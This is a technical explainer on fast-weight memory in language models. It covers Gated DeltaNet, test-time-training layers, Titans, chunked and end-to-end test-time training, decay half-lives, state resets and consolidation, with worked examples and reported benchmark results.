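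The newest release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, continues the pattern. Alibaba has published its weights, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the model's specifications, lists 40 layers, of which 30 are Gated DeltaNet. The other ten use sparse attention that selects at most about 2,000 earlier tokens for each query. Alibaba's larger Qwen4-Max, available only as an online service, has the same architecture.

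The three-in-four proportion is a design choice, and other models use different ones. *GDN primed HQwen3 8B Instruct*, the card for a hybrid model that its developers compare with Qwen3-8B, lists 18 attention layers and 18 Gated DeltaNet layers. Its developers also tried other memory layers in place of Gated DeltaNet. Gated KalmaNet (GKA), which solves a regularised least-squares problem over past tokens, performed better than Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba2 performed worse than both. This is some evidence that the more exact methods are worth the extra computation, at least in that set-up.

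The Qwen Team tested their choice by training three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model on 480 billion tokens each. One used full attention in every layer. The other two kept it in one layer out of four and filled the rest with either Gated DeltaNet or attention restricted to the last 128 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet version averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, against 51.2% for restricted attention and 49.9% for full attention. It beat full attention on every benchmark except one coding test. This is perhaps surprising, since full attention keeps every key and value and Gated DeltaNet's matrix doesn't. The Qwen Team say the comparison can't show which component caused each improvement.

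They kept some full attention because they thought no memory of finite size could exactly reproduce direct retrieval of individual tokens, and they found full attention particularly important for long texts. This complicates the train example. In a model like Qwen4-35B-A3B, the fast weights may hold the new arrival time, but the attention layers also keep keys and values for the tokens "7:15". If the model gives the right time, the answer could have come from either memory or both, and finding out which would require an experiment on the model's internals.

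## Test-time-training layers and Titans memories

A matrix memory maps any weighted sum of keys to the same weighted sum of their values. Suppose it returns 5 for the key (1, 0) and 10 for the key (0, 1). It must then return 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 for the key (0.6, 0.8). If the right value for the third key is 2, no update rule can make the matrix store all three associations.

A small neural network can change the answer for one key without changing the other two. Suppose it adds to the matrix a unit that computes *x* + *y* − 1 from a key (*x*, *y*) and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit outputs zero for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.4 for (0.6, 0.8). Adding −22.5 times this output to the matrix's answer changes the answer for (0.6, 0.8) from 11 to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. Test-time-training (TTT) layers and Titans can use small networks like this as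 their recurrent state, and they update the network's weights by gradient descent while the model reads.

### One token through a TTT layer

Ordinary training compresses a large amount of text into a network's weights. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed compressing the current text in the same way, into the weights of a much smaller network inside each layer.

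When a token arrives, the layer multiplies its vector by three matrices of slow weights to get a key, a value and a query, as DeltaNet does. It then runs the small network, *f*, on the key and measures how far the output is from the value:

$$\ell(W; x_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(k_t; W) - v_t \rVert^2$$

*W* stands for all the fast weights of the small network. (Sun and colleagues leave out the half, which only changes the step size.) They call this a reconstruction loss, because the network has to reconstruct one view of the token, the value, from another view, the key. Next, the layer takes one gradient step on this loss:

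$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \beta_t \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Finally, it runs the updated network on the query, and the output *f*(*q*; *W*) goes on to the rest of the model.

Sun and colleagues tested two small networks. The one in TTT-Linear is a single square matrix. The one in TTT-MLP has two layers of weights and a hidden layer four times as wide as the input, which gives it about eight times as many fast weights. Both also rescale the network's output to a standard size (layer normalisation) and add the input back to it.

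Without those two extras, the gradient step for a two-layer network has a simple form. Let *h* be the activations of the hidden layer for the current key, and *e* = *f*(*k*) − *v* the error. The step changes the two matrices like this:

$$W^{(2)} \leftarrow W^{(2)} - \beta\, e\, h^\top \qquad\qquad W^{(1)} \leftarrow W^{(1)} - \beta\, \delta\, k^\top$$

The first update is the delta rule with *h* in place of the key. In the second, δ is the error passed back through the second matrix and the hidden units, and the update changes the hidden activations that a given key produces. This memory therefore changes its addresses as well as what it stores at them, whereas a matrix memory changes only what it stores. As a result, one write can alter its outputs for many other keys in ways that their overlap with the new key doesn't predict.

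### How the outer loop trains the inner loop

The inner loop changes only *W*, and the outer loop, which is ordinary training on next-token prediction, sets everything else. If the inner loop could also change the matrices that produce keys and values, it could reduce the reconstruction loss without storing any information, by making every value zero.

A linear memory shows how the outer loop does this. Suppose the memory starts at *W*₀, reads one token, and then answers a query from the second token before that token's own write. Its output is

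$$z_2 = W_0 q_2 + \beta_1\,(v_1 - W_0 k_1)(k_1 \cdot q_2)$$

If this output leads to a poor prediction of the third token, training computes how to change each quantity in the formula to improve the prediction. A change in *v*₁ changes the output in proportion to β₁(*k*₁ · *q*₂), so the correction reaches the slow weights that produced the first token's value if the later query matches the earlier key. Corrections also reach the key, the query, the step size and *W*₀. Over many texts, training adjusts the slow weights to produce values that help with later predictions. The update formula already contains a gradient, so the outer loop must compute gradients of gradients.

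The starting weights *W*₀ are the same for every text, and Sun and colleagues train them in the outer loop too. The step size depends on the current token, as in DeltaNet.

In the first three TTT layers of a 125-million-parameter model, a single inner-loop step reduced the reconstruction loss on the current token. The loss after each step also fell over the course of 2,048-token texts, though it never reached zero.

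### When a TTT layer is a delta-rule or linear-attention layer

Without layer normalisation and the added input, TTT-Linear with one update per token is the same as DeltaNet. Sun and colleagues also prove that this stripped-down layer becomes linear attention, the additive memory, if *W*₀ is zero, β is 1, and the layer computes every gradient at *W*₀ instead of at the latest weights. This is because a zero matrix returns zero for every key, so the error is always −*v* and each step adds *v k*ᵀ.

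Whether a write adds to the stored value or corrects it depends on how out of date the weights are when the error is computed. As a compromise, Sun and colleagues divide the text into mini-batches of 16 tokens and compute all the gradients in a mini-batch at the weights left by the previous one, so that a chip can compute all 16 at once. In the plain linear case with β = 1 and an empty memory, writing 3 and then 5 at the same key gives 5 if the writes fall in different mini-batches, and 8, as in an additive memory, if they fall in the same one.

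This choice made a large difference to perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). With 125 million parameters, the layer equivalent to linear attention scored 15.23. Adding layer normalisation and a residual connection lowered the score to 14.05. Reducing the mini-batch from the whole 2,048-token text to 16 tokens lowered it to 12.35, the largest single improvement. Further changes, including a learned step size, lowered it to 11.09.

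Sun and colleagues compared models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a transformer and with Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba2. On texts of 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear did about as well as both. At 8,000 tokens, TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP both beat Mamba. On books, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while those of the TTT models and the transformer kept improving up to 32,000. For the same amount of arithmetic, TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear on short texts but better on long ones, where its larger state was useful. However, TTT-MLP ran much slower than the amount of arithmetic would suggest.

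Sun and colleagues show that the TTT framework is general enough to include standard attention, if the "learner" stores every key and value and averages the values, weighted by similarity, which is a standard statistical method. By that definition, a transformer also trains at test time when it stores new keys and values, so the name "test-time training" is weak evidence that a model is doing something that deserves to be called learning.

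### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) keeps the loss that compares the memory's output for a key with the value, under the name "associative memory loss", but changes how the model uses the gradient.

*Titans* calls the gradient of the memory's loss "surprise", by analogy with the finding that people remember events that violate their expectations. The paper describes it as a gradient with respect to the input, but the update needs the gradient with respect to the memory's weights. For a linear memory, this gradient is the error multiplied by the key, so it is large when the memory returns the wrong value. It does not measure how unexpected the word itself is. A rare name produces a small gradient if the memory already returns the right value for its key, while a word as common as "the" may produce a large one.

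Behrouz and colleagues worried that after a few very surprising tokens the gradient could become tiny, and the memory would miss what came next. They therefore keep a running total of past surprise, *U*, as in gradient descent with momentum:

$$U_t = \mu_t U_{t-1} - \beta_t \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$$W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1} + U_t$$

Here β and α are the step size and decay from Gated DeltaNet, and μ controls how much past surprise carries over. The Titans paper uses different letters. The model computes all three from the current token. A μ near zero drops past surprise, which may be useful when the subject changes.

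Momentum lets a surprising token keep changing the memory for some time after the model has read it. Suppose the memory is empty, β and μ are both 0.5, and α is 1. The model reads a token with key (1, 0) and value 3, then tokens whose keys are orthogonal to that one. The first step raises the value returned for (1, 0) to 1.5. Momentum raises it to 2.25 and then 2.625 over the next two tokens, and it continues to approach 3 after that.

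In the example, momentum carries forward the write for the surprising token itself. A later token with an orthogonal key gets a write of the same size as it would without momentum. Behrouz and colleagues describe a somewhat different effect. They compare momentum with the way a shocking moment holds a person's attention, so that the person remembers the whole episode, and they conclude that the memory stores tokens close to surprising ones.

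Momentum also adds to what the model has to carry, since *U* contains as many numbers as *W*.

Titans measures the error before its forgetting gate, α, shrinks the memory, a slight difference from Gated DeltaNet, which shrinks the memory first. If a linear memory returns 5 and the model writes 5 again with α = 0.9, β = 1 and no momentum, Gated DeltaNet corrects for the decay and the memory still returns 5. Under the Titans rule the error is zero, so the decay goes uncorrected and the memory returns 4.5.

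### Three memories in one model

A full Titans model combines this neural memory with two others. Attention over a limited stretch of recent text acts as short-term memory. The neural memory keeps changing as the model reads, and Behrouz and colleagues call it long-term memory. Persistent memory is a set of learned vectors that the model places in front of every input. These vectors contain knowledge about the task and stay fixed during use, so they are slow weights.

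The three can work together in several ways. In the "memory as a context" version, the model divides the text into segments. It queries the neural memory with the current segment, then places the retrieved vectors and the persistent vectors in front of the segment. Attention processes them all together, and its output both updates the neural memory and contributes to the layer's result. In the train example, when the model reaches the segment containing the question, it could retrieve the arrival time from the neural memory even if attention could no longer reach the message. Another version runs attention and the neural memory side by side and combines their outputs with a gate, and a third puts the neural memory before attention as a separate layer.

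Behrouz and colleagues trained models with up to 760 million parameters. At that size, the neural memory without attention had a perplexity of 20.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 21.2 for Gated DeltaNet, 24.2 for TTT and 25.2 for a transformer. Its advantage was much larger in long texts. When models trained on texts of 4,000 tokens had to find a number hidden in 16,000 tokens, the neural memory alone succeeded 80.2% of the time and the memory-as-a-context version 97.4%, compared with 5.4% for DeltaNet and 4.4% for TTT.

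When one component of the Titans memory was changed at a time, accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to 87.1% without momentum, to 85.6% without forgetting, and to 85.3% with a single matrix in place of the deeper network. Deeper memories had lower perplexity but were slower to train.

The paper also reports that Titans beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through very long documents. One of the two comparisons was between a Titans model fine-tuned for the benchmark and GPT-4 as a general-purpose model. That result is good evidence that the memory can retain facts across long documents, but it is a poor measure of how well the two models reason in general.

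### What *Titans Revisited* found

The Titans paper said its code would be available soon, but no official code was public when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tried to rebuild the model in *Titans Revisited*. The original paper also left important details unclear, such as whether a prediction should use every segment or only the last one, and how many attention heads and layers to use. It didn't separate the effect of updating the memory at test time from the effects of other components. Di Nepi and colleagues therefore built a small version, specified every choice, and tested it on three tasks.

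The first task was filling in hidden words in news articles. The memory-as-a-context model scored 4.31% on F1, a measure of accuracy, and 3.99% without its neural memory. An ordinary transformer with similar computing requirements scored 4.20%. These scores are all very low, so they are weak evidence about large language models. The second task was predicting which film a person would watch next. Adding the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established system called BERT4Rec scored 0.45. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to dividing the input into short segments of 32 to 128 tokens, because larger segments gave better results.

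On the third task, forecasting temperatures in electrical equipment, the neural memory on its own did slightly better than its competitors. But its error was 0.487, compared with 0.420 on the same dataset in the original paper. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of their version and to its sensitivity to settings. Their version of a competing model, iTransformer, also did worse than in the original paper (0.493 against 0.454), so some of the gap probably comes from differences in the set-up.

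The last experiment tested learning at test time by updating only the memory's weights over 50 passes through the data, with the rest of the model frozen. Accuracy and F1 barely changed, and they slowly got worse with more training. One suggested reason is that the frozen layers kept producing the same keys and values while the memory changed. This is a limitation for anyone who hopes such a memory could keep improving a finished model. It doesn't show that the updates are useless within a single text, because making 50 passes over a large collection is very different from reading a message once. The tests that removed the memory don't settle whether the updates help either, because they removed the whole component instead of just stopping its updates.

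*On Memory* (2025) also independently tests the Titans memory, in models that predict the next frame of a video. The memory did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality, though it had a lower error in the model's internal representation. One possible reason is that the memory keeps surprising inputs, while the next frame depends mostly on recent ones.

### Why updates come in chunks

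DeltaNet's chunked algorithm gives exactly the token-by-token result because each write is a linear function of the state. This method doesn't work for a deeper memory, because each token's gradient depends nonlinearly on weights that every earlier token has changed (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026, *ParaTTT*). TTT-MLP and Titans therefore approximate the result by computing every gradient in a mini-batch with the weights from the start of that mini-batch.

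Mini-batches of 16 tokens still leave modern chips mostly idle, and such methods often use less than 5% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, according to *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026). LaCT, the large-chunk method from *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025), instead adds up the losses over hundreds or thousands of tokens and updates the fast weights once at the end of the chunk. This uses the chip efficiently and makes a larger state practical.

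The drawback is that every query in a chunk reads the weights left by the previous chunk, so the fast weights contain nothing from the current one. If the message about the train, the recipe and the question all fall in the same chunk, the fast weights can't supply the arrival time. LaCT relies on attention over a window of recent tokens to recall such details. This window is essential. When Loo and colleagues trained LaCT without it, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 463, compared with about 26 for TTT-MLP.

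Large chunks also make the additive behaviour worse. If the same key and value occur ten times in one chunk, a plain linear memory with β = 1 that starts empty returns ten times the right value. LaCT limits this kind of growth by rescaling the weights after each update, as *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) describes.

LaCT also averages the momentum coefficients over a chunk, so the model can't use them to give one token's gradient more lasting influence than another's. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency* introduces E²-TTT, which keeps a separate step size, momentum and decay for each token. It still computes every gradient at the weights from the start of the chunk, but calculates exactly how much each gradient should count by the end of the chunk. After training on texts of about 2,000 tokens, E²-TTT found 93.6% of pass-keys at 16,000 tokens, while LaCT found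 3.0%. When the researchers averaged momentum and decay over each chunk in their own model, its score at 8,000 tokens fell from 95.4% to 6.8%, but its language modelling was about as good as before, so a model can predict text well even when its fast weights retain very little that it can retrieve later.

ParaTTT addresses the out-of-date gradients by first guessing the gradients in the memory's hidden layers for all tokens, starting from zero. Given these gradients, the hidden layers' weights follow a linear rule, which a chip can compute in parallel. The method computes the weights implied by the guess, runs an exact gated delta rule for the last layer, and passes the errors back to improve the guess. The true token-by-token result is a fixed point of this process, so a correct guess would come back unchanged.

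Loo and colleagues normally use two rounds. At 4,000 tokens, two rounds were as accurate as TTT-MLP's approximation with mini-batches of about five tokens, and ran 32 times as fast. A full model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast as TTT-MLP, but only about a third as fast as models with matrix memories. With 1.3 billion parameters, ParaTTT had a perplexity of 15.2, compared with 15.8 for Gated DeltaNet and 15.0 for a transformer (lower is better). On a test of extracting facts from web pages, it scored 62.8%, compared with 59.0% for Gated DeltaNet and 75.3% for the transformer.

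ParaTTT approximates the updates when it processes a prompt, but computes them exactly when it generates text one token at a time. The same sentence can therefore produce slightly different fast weights depending on whether it was in the prompt or was generated by the model.

### Training the fast weights on the next token

TTT layers, Titans and LaCT give each memory its own loss, which trains it to return the right value for a key. Only the outer loop connects that task with predicting text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) removes this intermediate task. Its method, TTT-E2E, takes gradient steps directly on the next-token loss as the model processes the text. If the model predicted "6:40" and the text continues with "7:15", the fast weights change to make "7:15" more likely in that context.

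TTT-E2E builds on dynamic evaluation, an older practice of continuing to train a finished language model on the text it is processing. Ordinary training, however, prepares a model to predict well with its current weights, not to improve after a few more gradient steps. In TTT-E2E, the outer loop measures the loss on each part of a training text after the model has updated itself on the earlier parts, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that loss. Tandon and colleagues compared the two methods on a toy transformer with no attention, whose predictions would otherwise depend only on the current token. Dynamic evaluation barely helped, while TTT-E2E with an update after every token did almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

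The full-sized model is a transformer in which each token can attend to only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates the MLP layers (the feed-forward layers between the attention layers) in the last quarter of the network. Updating the attention layers as well made training unstable. Each updated block has a second MLP that stays fixed, so that the updates don't erase what the model learned in training. When the model generates a long text, it also updates itself on its own output after every 1,000 tokens.

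To test whether the loss matters, Tandon and colleagues started from a model with LaCT-style memories and changed one thing at a time. At 8,000 tokens and 760 million parameters, plain window attention had a next-token loss of 2.827. Adding memories with their own local losses lowered it to 2.818, and replacing those losses with the next-token loss lowered it to 2.806. This second gain is small but larger than the gain from adding local memories. The final design, which updates fewer but larger layers, has a state about five times the size and takes half as long to process a prompt.

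With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet did worse than full attention on long texts. TTT-E2E processed a prompt of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Training at 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long as with full attention, because gradients of gradients are slow to compute.

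Learning during use does not explain all of the lower loss. The advantage over full attention is largest near the start of a text and is present even in the first 1,000 tokens, before the fast weights have changed. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the next 1,000 tokens because later updates will prepare the model for what follows. The updates do seem to matter further on, since window attention without them had the worst loss at 128,000 tokens.

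The weak point is recall of details. The table shows how often each 3-billion-parameter model found a pass-key hidden in a long text. The second column is the calculated share of the text that an 8,000-token window covers.

| Length of text | Share in window | Full attention | Window attention only | Gated DeltaNet with window | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
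| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6.3% | 99% | 7% | 7% | 6% |

TTT-E2E's results almost exactly match the share of the text that fits in the attention window. It seems to have found the pass-key when it was still in the window and almost never otherwise, so the fast weights contributed nothing measurable to this task. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant, and a pass-key is by design irrelevant to the text around it. The choice of loss can't be the whole explanation, because Gated DeltaNet and the LaCT-style model, which do store keys and values, did no better. All the models were first trained on texts of 8,000 tokens, which fit entirely within the window, so this training may have done little to teach them to store such details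 elsewhere.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) presents a method that works with existing transformers. Each adapted layer has a local target, as in a TTT layer, but the target comes from the activations that the same layer receives at the next token. The fast weights can then learn something about what comes next without backpropagation through the whole network. The model first needs some further training. Then, given a prompt, it solves one least-squares problem over up to 8,192 tokens and changes a matrix in each adapted layer before it answers.

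These models keep full attention, so the fast weights don't have to hold the details alone. The method improved Llama 3.1 8B by 3.9 points on RULER, a set of long-context tests that includes hidden-item searches, and by 5.6 points on questions about real long documents. Ouyang and colleagues also used the same data and computation to test three targets that blend activations from several neighbouring tokens. The next-token target beat all three by at least five points on RULER at every length they tested.

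## How long the changes last

A change to the fast weights can end when a later write replaces it, a decay gate shrinks it, or the system discards the whole state at the start of a new text. Overwriting and decay happen while the model reads, at rates that depend on the text. The system discards the state only if whoever runs the model chooses to reset it.

### Overwriting

The delta rule weakens an old association whenever the model writes at a key that overlaps with the old key. If both keys have length 1, a write of strength β at key *k′* multiplies the old association's contribution at its own key *k* by

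$$1 - \beta\,(k \cdot k')^2$$

In the earlier example, a write at (0.6, 0.8) changed the answer for the key (1, 0) from 5 to 9.2. Only 3.2 of the 9.2 comes from the old association, which has lost 36% of its strength, and the other 6 comes from the new one.

Even without a decay gate, a memory can lose old content quickly through many writes whose keys overlap slightly with older ones. Two random directions in 128 dimensions, the size of a head in Qwen3.5 4B, have an average squared overlap of 1/128. A write at a random key with β = 1 therefore removes about 0.8% of an old association on average, and 88 such writes remove half of it. With β = 0.1, removing half takes almost 900 writes. Trained models don't produce random keys, so these figures are only a rough guide.

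### Decay and half-lives

If the decay gate α has the same value for *n* tokens, a fraction αⁿ of the stored content is left. The half-life is the number of tokens after which half is left:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \alpha}$$

The table gives half-lives for four values of α, and how much of a stored arrival time would remain after a 500-token soup recipe if nothing overwrote it.

| α per token | Half-life in tokens | Left after 500 tokens |
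|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 95% |

A small increase in α, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the half-life ten times as long. In Gated DeltaNet, α changes from token to token, and the fraction of a change that remains is the product of all the values since. A hundred tokens at 0.999 followed by one at 0.1 leave 9%.

*ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the write rules of about twenty designs. The original DeltaNet and TTT layers have no decay gate, so their stored information weakens only through later writes. RetNet applies the same fixed decay factor α at every token. RWKV-7 computes different decay rates for different parts of its memory matrix, so some parts can have short half-lives and others long ones.

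A half-life measures how fast a stored value weakens, not whether the model can still use it. At half strength, "7:15" may be easy to recover if little else in the memory overlaps with its key, and impossible if a lot does.

### What a reset removes

Memories with learned starting weights have two parts, which Loo and colleagues write out explicitly for ParaTTT:

$$W_t = W_0 + \Delta W_t$$

Here *W*₀ stands for the starting weights, and Δ*W* for the change the current text has made to them. The model sets Δ*W* to zero at the start of each new sequence. Matrix memories such as DeltaNet usually start from zero, so Δ*W* is their whole memory.

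The split also affects what decay does. In ParaTTT the gate shrinks only Δ*W*, so without new writes the memory drifts back to its starting weights. The Titans rule shrinks all of *W*, including the values learned in training. Suppose one weight starts at 2, a write raises it to 5, and ten tokens follow with α = 0.9 and no further writes. The weight falls to about 3.0 in ParaTTT, on its way back to 2, and to about 1.7 under the Titans rule (without momentum), on its way to zero.

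Resetting the fast weights between sequences is standard. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) return them to their learned starting values before each sequence. Their language models also skip writing to the fast weights for the last chunk of a text, since the result would never be used.

The fast weights therefore carry nothing the model reads in one conversation into the next. If someone mentions on Monday that their train arrives at 7:15 and opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the fast weights no longer hold the arrival time, even if the gate had given it a half-life of a million tokens.

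### Saving and reloading a state

The update rules don't require this reset. The state is an array of numbers, so an operator can save it to disk, load it a month later, or copy it into two conversations that then develop separately. Decay happens only when the model processes tokens, so a saved state doesn't fade. It has to be used with the slow weights that produced it, because a different model would compute different keys and queries.

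In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) make a small allowance for states carried over from earlier. Their memory stores each token's value under the previous token's key, so there is nothing to write at the first token of a sequence. The decay gate would still shrink a carried state at that token, so they switch the update off there.

Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, built CLAM, a system designed to carry a state between conversations. After each session, a separate network reads the language model's activations and updates a fixed-size state. It then converts the state into an adapter, a small set of changes to add to the language model's frozen weights, which the system keeps for the user's next question. A gate controls how much of each part of the state a session replaces. If each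 session replaces 10%, the half-life of the state's contents is between six and seven sessions, ignoring a rescaling step.

Suri and Manocha tested CLAM on questions about long chat histories. With a model of 2 billion parameters, the saved adapter weights alone gave 21.9% correct answers, passages retrieved from the old chats gave 40.6%, and the two together gave 47.7%. The saved weights therefore helped when added to retrieval but were a poor substitute for it. On a second benchmark, the combination did worse than retrieval alone on questions about facts that had since changed (51.7% against 62.1%). This may be due to chance, since there were only about 30 such questions, but outdated content is a risk for any memory that nobody clears.

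A system can also keep information across conversations without changing any weights. *Consolidator* (2026) does this with a separate memory that the network writes to.

### "Training" or "memorization"

*ATLAS* calls these updates "test time memorization" rather than the more common "test-time training" because the model stores and retrieves information only within the current context, and the updates change neither the slow weights nor the memory's starting weights. Once the memory is cleared, typically no learning or skill carries over to the next context. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) similarly uses "test-time memory" for fast weights that belong to one sequence.

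This argument relies partly on the slow weights and starting weights, which stay the same whatever the operator does. It also relies on the content being lost, which happens only if someone clears the memory. If the operator saved the state instead, the updates would be the same but their effects would carry over. Whether the updates count as "training" or "memorization" therefore depends partly on how people use the model, unless learning doesn't need to last.

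In *Nested Learning*, four of the same researchers (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) later described test-time training and test-time memorization as two names for in-context learning, in which the knowledge disappears with the context. They also call ordinary training in-context learning.

### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form lasting new ones. The comparison rests on the fact that nothing in a model's context changes its trained weights.

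The paper describes a model as a set of learning processes, each with its own objective, data and parameters. It orders them by update frequency, the number of times a part changes per unit of time. When a matrix-memory model trains on one text of 2,000 tokens at a time, its fast weights change 2,000 times for every change to its slow weights. When a transformer is in use, its feed-forward layers never change, so their frequency is zero. The paper assigns attention an infinite frequency because attention computes a new answer from the stored keys and values for every query.

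The continuum memory system covers the range between these extremes. It replaces a feed-forward layer with several networks that update at different intervals, for example one every 500 tokens and another every 2,000. Each network adds up its gradients over its interval, then applies them together. If an update to one network erases something, another network on a different schedule may still contain it. But slow updates don't guarantee permanence, because in one version of the system each network returns to a learned starting point at the end of its own context.

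Hope combines this system with a modified Titans memory. The small networks that compute the keys, values, step sizes and decay rates also change as the model reads, and only the matrix that produces queries stays fixed. Fast weights therefore also help determine what the model writes to memory, whereas usually a slow network determines this and a fast one stores the result.

For the continual-learning tests, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models by making their feed-forward layers update at several frequencies, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. One test added new categories of text over time, such as new kinds of customer request to a bank. Hope was more accurate than ordinary in-context learning and two methods designed to limit forgetting.

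In another test, the models had to use material in their context to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages they had not seen in training. When the models learned one language at a time, Hope matched or beat ordinary in-context learning. When they learned both in sequence, ordinary in-context learning fell almost to the level the model had reached before it saw the material. Hope with three extra memory levels nearly matched the score ordinary in-context learning had reached on one language at a time. This is good evidence that having several update speeds helps a model keep an earlier task while it learns a later one. The test doesn't show how long the model would retain the languages afterward, or whether it would retain them after a reset.

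The continuum memory system also helps with ordinary text, but another part of Hope matters more. Removing the memory system raised perplexity from 12.2 to 13.0, while keeping the network that computes the values fixed raised it to 13.9. The paper says it has not solved catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a network learns new ones, and describes some forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity.

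### Do training and in-context learning differ only in timescale?

*Nested Learning* describes pre-training as in-context learning with all the training data as an extremely long context. On this view, training a model and using it are fundamentally the same, because both compress data into parameters, though at different speeds.

The claim is most convincing for the continuum memory system. Its networks can all use the next-token loss, so two of them may differ mainly in how often they update.

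The idea that the inner loop differs from pre-training only in how often it updates is much less convincing for TTT layers and Titans, where the inner and outer loops have different objectives. Cai and colleagues state that their two loops optimise different quantities. Slowing DeltaNet's inner loop to one update per text would not turn it into pre-training, because it would still only be storing values under keys. Models that update equally often can also learn quite different things. The toy version of TTT-E2E updates after every token, as DeltaNet does, but its target is the actual next token instead of a value the model has computed.

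*Nested Learning* lists an objective for every level, so its framework can record this difference. But the ordering doesn't reflect it, and neither does the slogan that pre-training is in-context learning with a long context.

The outer loop shapes the inner loop's writes, but the inner loop has no comparable way to adjust the outer one, and Cai and colleagues note that outer updates stop once the model is in use. A list of update frequencies leaves out this mostly one-way dependence, as well as whether anything stored in the fast weights ever reaches the slower ones. *Nested Learning* discusses such transfers separately and finds that most models with matrix memories have none. TTT layers and Titans have learned starting weights, but these stop changing when training ends.

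### Moving fast changes into slower weights

In neuroscience, consolidation is the process that turns a fragile new memory into a stable one. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) argue that Hope has only a weak form of it. Hope's slower networks learn while the model reads, but this only postpones forgetting, because new knowledge has to fit into the same number of parameters and each update uses only the current context.

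Their remedy is an offline phase in which the model stops taking in new text. It begins when a fast network is due for an update that could erase what it has stored:

1. The system computes the fast network's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new parameters to the next slower network.
3. It trains only these new parameters, so that the model with the updated fast network gives the same outputs as the old model did. The training text comes from the model itself.
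4. It applies the update to the fast network.

The old content should then survive in the slower network, even though the fast one has changed. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about new material and trains on the most useful ones.

To test whether new facts last, the researchers had models learn from passages and then answer questions without seeing the passages again. After one passage, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 48.9% with the full method, but only to 35.7% without dreaming. After 200 passages, accuracy was 46.2% with the full method and 36.2% without dreaming. Information from a text can therefore remain in the weights after the text is removed, though most of the gain came from dreaming, the extra training on generated text, and much less from the transfer between fast and slow networks.

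The translation test is harder to interpret. *Language Models Need Sleep* reports nearly the same result as *Nested Learning*, with Hope-3 again recovering most of its single-language performance. But *Nested Learning* describes Hope-3 as having three extra levels of memory, while *Language Models Need Sleep* describes it as having three stages of offline consolidation, so the result doesn't show how much the offline phase added.

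## What the updates do in trained models

Suppose a model with fast weights reads that a train arrives at 6:40, then that it is delayed until 7:15, and later gives the correct arrival time. The delta rule suggests that the state stored the first time and a later write replaced it. This explanation makes three claims: the state affects the model's predictions, it stores associations that the model can look up, and new writes correct old ones. Some of these claims can be true without the others. A state could improve predictions by tracking the style of a text without storing any arrival time, or it could store both times and never replace either.

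### Four results that look bad for memory

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that test-time-training layers do not work as memories. They studied layers whose inner loop trains a small network to return values for keys, a group that excludes TTT-E2E. They mainly tested a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, but also used a smaller LaCT model that predicts how a scene looks from a new camera position, and ViTTT, an image classifier with TTT layers.

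In the first experiment, trained LaCT models ran extra inner-loop steps. If the inner loop stores associations, more steps should store them better and improve the model. The inner loss fell, but both the language model and the scene model got steadily worse.

Next they trained new models from scratch using gradient ascent for every inner-loop update, which raised the inner loss. In another test they looked up the memory with the key in place of the query. The table shows the results. PSNR measures how closely a predicted image matches the real one.

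| Version | LaCT language model, perplexity (lower is better) | LaCT scene model, PSNR (higher is better) | ViTTT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change hurt performance much, and the language model improved slightly with both. Finally, Liu and colleagues plotted the scene model's queries and keys and found that they formed clearly different clusters. A network trained on keys would then receive queries unlike any of its training inputs.

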